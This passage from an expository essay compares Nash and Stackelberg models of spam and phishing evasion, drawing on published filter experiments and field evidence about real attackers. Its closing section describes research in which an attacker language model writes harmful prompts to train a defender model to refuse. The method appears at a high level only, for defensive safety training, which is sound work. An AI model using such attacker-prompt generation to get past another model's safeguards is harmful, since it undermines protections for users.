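In this example, the outcome is the same whether both players move simultaneously or the learner leads, because people shift by the full distance whatever the weights are. The outcome changes only if the data generator leads.

This preference does not extend to every prediction game. Solving the one-email example for all three orders gives the following:

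| Who moves first | Weight $w$ | Edited message $\dot{x}$ | Learner's cost | Sender's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.290 | 0.837 | 0.621 | 0.835 |
| Neither | 0.346 | 0.803 | 0.624 | 0.861 |
| Sender | 0.310 | 0.694 | 0.639 | 0.853 |

Here both players do best if the learner leads. When the sender leads, they edit more than in the simultaneous game, because weakening the feature makes the learner rely on it less. A provider therefore cannot assume that retraining faster will produce a better equilibrium, even though retraining makes its filter more accurate on the latest campaign.

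### Speed without foresight

A player who adapts slowly is a leader only if it also anticipates how the faster player will react. Brückner assumed that spammers care only about the profit from the current campaign. If such spammers respond each week to the last filter they saw, and the provider then retrains on their messages, the two sides alternate best responses. If this process converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. It does so in the one-email example, where the weight approaches 0.346. Slow spammers who anticipated the provider's retraining would instead bring the weight to 0.310.

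Repeated retraining can therefore support any of the three models, depending on which side is faster and how far ahead the slower side looks. The results of Zrnic and colleagues apply when one side updates far more often than the other, and do not cover cases where both update at similar speeds. They also assume that the learner can tell how fast the data generator adapts.

Their method for a learner that leads has a big advantage over the 2011 game because the learner doesn't need to know the data generator's costs. It deploys slightly different models, measures its loss after people have responded, and moves towards the models that did better. In principle, this avoids having to estimate $\rho_G$. But the method is slow. In their simulations, the slower player made 50,000 moves, which would take about 137 years for a provider that changed its filter once a day. A usable answer might come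 much earlier, but a real spam campaign would also change in the meantime for reasons unrelated to the filter.

### The 2011 comparison

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer compared the two kinds of filter on the same four email corpora as in the later Nash experiments. The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss did significantly better than Nash logistic regression in 16 of the 80 comparisons and significantly worse in 14, with no significant difference in the other 50. The Stackelberg filter with linear loss did better in 17 and worse in 33, and the one with worst-case loss did better in 2 and worse in 57.

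Only the first of these results is much evidence about the order of moves. The linear and worst-case variants also change what the sender wants, so they may have lost to the Nash filter for reasons unrelated to who moves first. When both players have logistic loss functions, the result is close to a tie.

The results against other filters slightly favour Nash:

| Opponent | Nash logistic regression | Stackelberg with logistic loss |
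|---|---|---|
| SVM | 72:0 | 69:6 |
| Logistic regression | 72:0 | 57:5 |
| Invar-SVM | 40:6 | 30:18 |
| Stackelberg with worst-case loss | 57:2 | 48:9 |
| Stackelberg with linear loss | 33:17 | 23:10 |

Brückner and Scheffer emphasize that the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss has more wins than losses against every other method. Nash logistic regression loses narrowly to that filter, but it beats each of the other five methods by a larger margin of wins over losses than the filter does.

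Even these margins depend on how the researchers tuned the filters. In 2011, they chose the regularization parameters by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of a sample and tests on the rest. All the mail came from one period, so this could hardly measure how senders would later change their messages. In the 2012 paper, they tuned on somewhat newer mail and fixed $\rho_G$ in advance. Nash logistic regression then beat the ordinary SVM 57 to 8, compared with 72 to 0 in 2011. A change in procedure that shifts a result this much could easily reverse a score of 16 to 14.

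### Why later mail cannot show who moved first

Even with better tuning, this comparison would not test who moves first. The emails were sent before either filter existed, and the corpora do not record what the senders knew about the filters in use at the time.

The two games can also produce the same filter. In the one-email example, a Stackelberg learner with $\rho_L = 1$ and a Nash learner with $\rho_L = 1.27$ both choose a weight of 0.290. If researchers tune $\rho_L$ to whatever works best, they can't tell these two learners apart by accuracy. With thousands of words the match is usually not exact, but both learners still train on spam with lowered scores, and tuning can hide much of the difference between them.

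A provider could test this more directly by running two different filters on randomly chosen halves of its mailboxes. If the spam sent to each half gradually became better at passing that half's filter than the other one, the senders must be learning from the filter they faced. If it did not, they might be unable to observe the filter, or they might not be trying. The speed of the change would also show how quickly senders adapt, which the argument of Zrnic and colleagues depends on.

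### What real evaders do

Field evidence suggests that many evaders fit neither game well. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers mostly guess or use simple rules of thumb. In the Stackelberg game, the follower moves every message along the linear filter's weight vector $w$, which is the gradient of the filter's score. An evader who never computes gradients is not making that move, although they may arrive at a similar message by trial and error.

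Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of AI failures and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples. They then examined data from a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages. The vast majority of these were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked more closely at some of the others and found techniques that had been known for decades.

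New kinds of pages are a problem for both games, as was the earlier switch from watch spam to drug spam. But the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would miss an evader who tested a page until the detector was confident that it was harmless. It would include one who edited a page just enough to get through, because that page would end up near the detector's boundary. The researchers say they cannot yet prove that real attackers do not compute gradients.

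It is also hard to infer an evader's reasoning from its output. Two researchers examined 100 of the phishing pages and tried to identify how each had evaded the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses these pages, notes that only the person who made a page could confirm such an interpretation. The same page could come from a lucky guess, a series of tests or a calculated response, and each would fit a different model of the evader.

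**How much evaders can observe.** Apruzzese and colleagues call some detection systems "invisible" because outsiders may not know whether, when or why the system reacted to them. One example is Facebook's spam detection, which responds with a delay and has several layers, all of which a spammer must get past. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks such as repeated testing. This limited visibility supports Brückner and colleagues' claim that full information is too pessimistic an assumption. The delay also slows the spammer's learning, so in the terms of Zrnic and colleagues it makes the provider more likely to be the faster player.

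Persistent evaders can still learn something. *Facebook Immune System*, an earlier account by the company's engineers Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes attackers with ample funding, skilled full-time staff, compromised accounts and access to global botnets. Such a group can run many experiments. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their expertise in the field. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so saving queries seems to have taken time. These contestants knew they were facing a detector and received answers to their queries, which makes them closer to Stackelberg followers than most real evaders are.

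Access also varies between applications. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers on computer networks cannot inspect the intrusion detectors, and that these detectors are not built to answer queries from outsiders. However, its claim about what attackers actually do relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, so it is not independent evidence on that point.

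Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part of an attack is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without an obvious common trait, not optimizing an adversarial example. The data generator's regularizer leaves out this kind of fixed cost. It penalizes each message according to how far the message moves, though large changes may cost almost nothing once the tool exists.

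A provider that wanted to set $\rho_G$ from published estimates of these costs would find almost none. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences held between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

**How often evasion happens.** Whichever game describes the evaders, a provider may not need either one if they are rare. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, compare an ordinary model with a robust one. They assume that every attack succeeds against the ordinary model, and that the robust model makes no more mistakes on attacks than on other data. If all mistakes are equally costly, the robust model is worthwhile when

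$$p\,A > z ,$$

where $p$ is the share of inputs that are attacks, $A$ is the accuracy of the ordinary model without attacks, and $z$ is the accuracy that the robust model gives up. With 95 percent accuracy and attacks in 1 percent of cases, the robust model has to be at least 94.05 percent accurate. This leaves out the cost of training it. Raff and colleagues conclude that most applications have no immediate need for robust models, though they make exceptions where attacks are frequent or especially costly.

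How much damage evaders do matters far more to this calculation than whether they move first or second. In the earlier spam results, the formula would favour the Nash filter if senders edited more than 3.4 percent of messages, given how the two logistic filters did on the commercial provider's unedited mail. The actual break-even point was about 72 percent, because the simulated sender's edits fell far short of the complete success that the formula assumes.

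### Language models as attacker and defender

Researchers now use similar games to train language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker model writes a prompt, a defender model answers, and a reward model scores the answer in a zero-sum game. The paper proves that if the two reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to any prompt is safe by that score. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) also let the attacker move first, but they require the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker would not choose (a subgame perfect equilibrium). They argue that this makes every answer safe, whereas the earlier result guarantees safety only on average. Their proof assumes that a safe refusal is always available, and the guarantee follows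 almost immediately because an optimal answer cannot score worse than a refusal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing this equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for large language models, so their training only approximates it and the guarantee does not cover the models they trained. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) also treats safety training as a game between two models. In the first two papers, the attacker moves first within a single exchange, but a deployed model's weights are fixed before a user writes a prompt, so the defender still commits first in the prediction game's sense.
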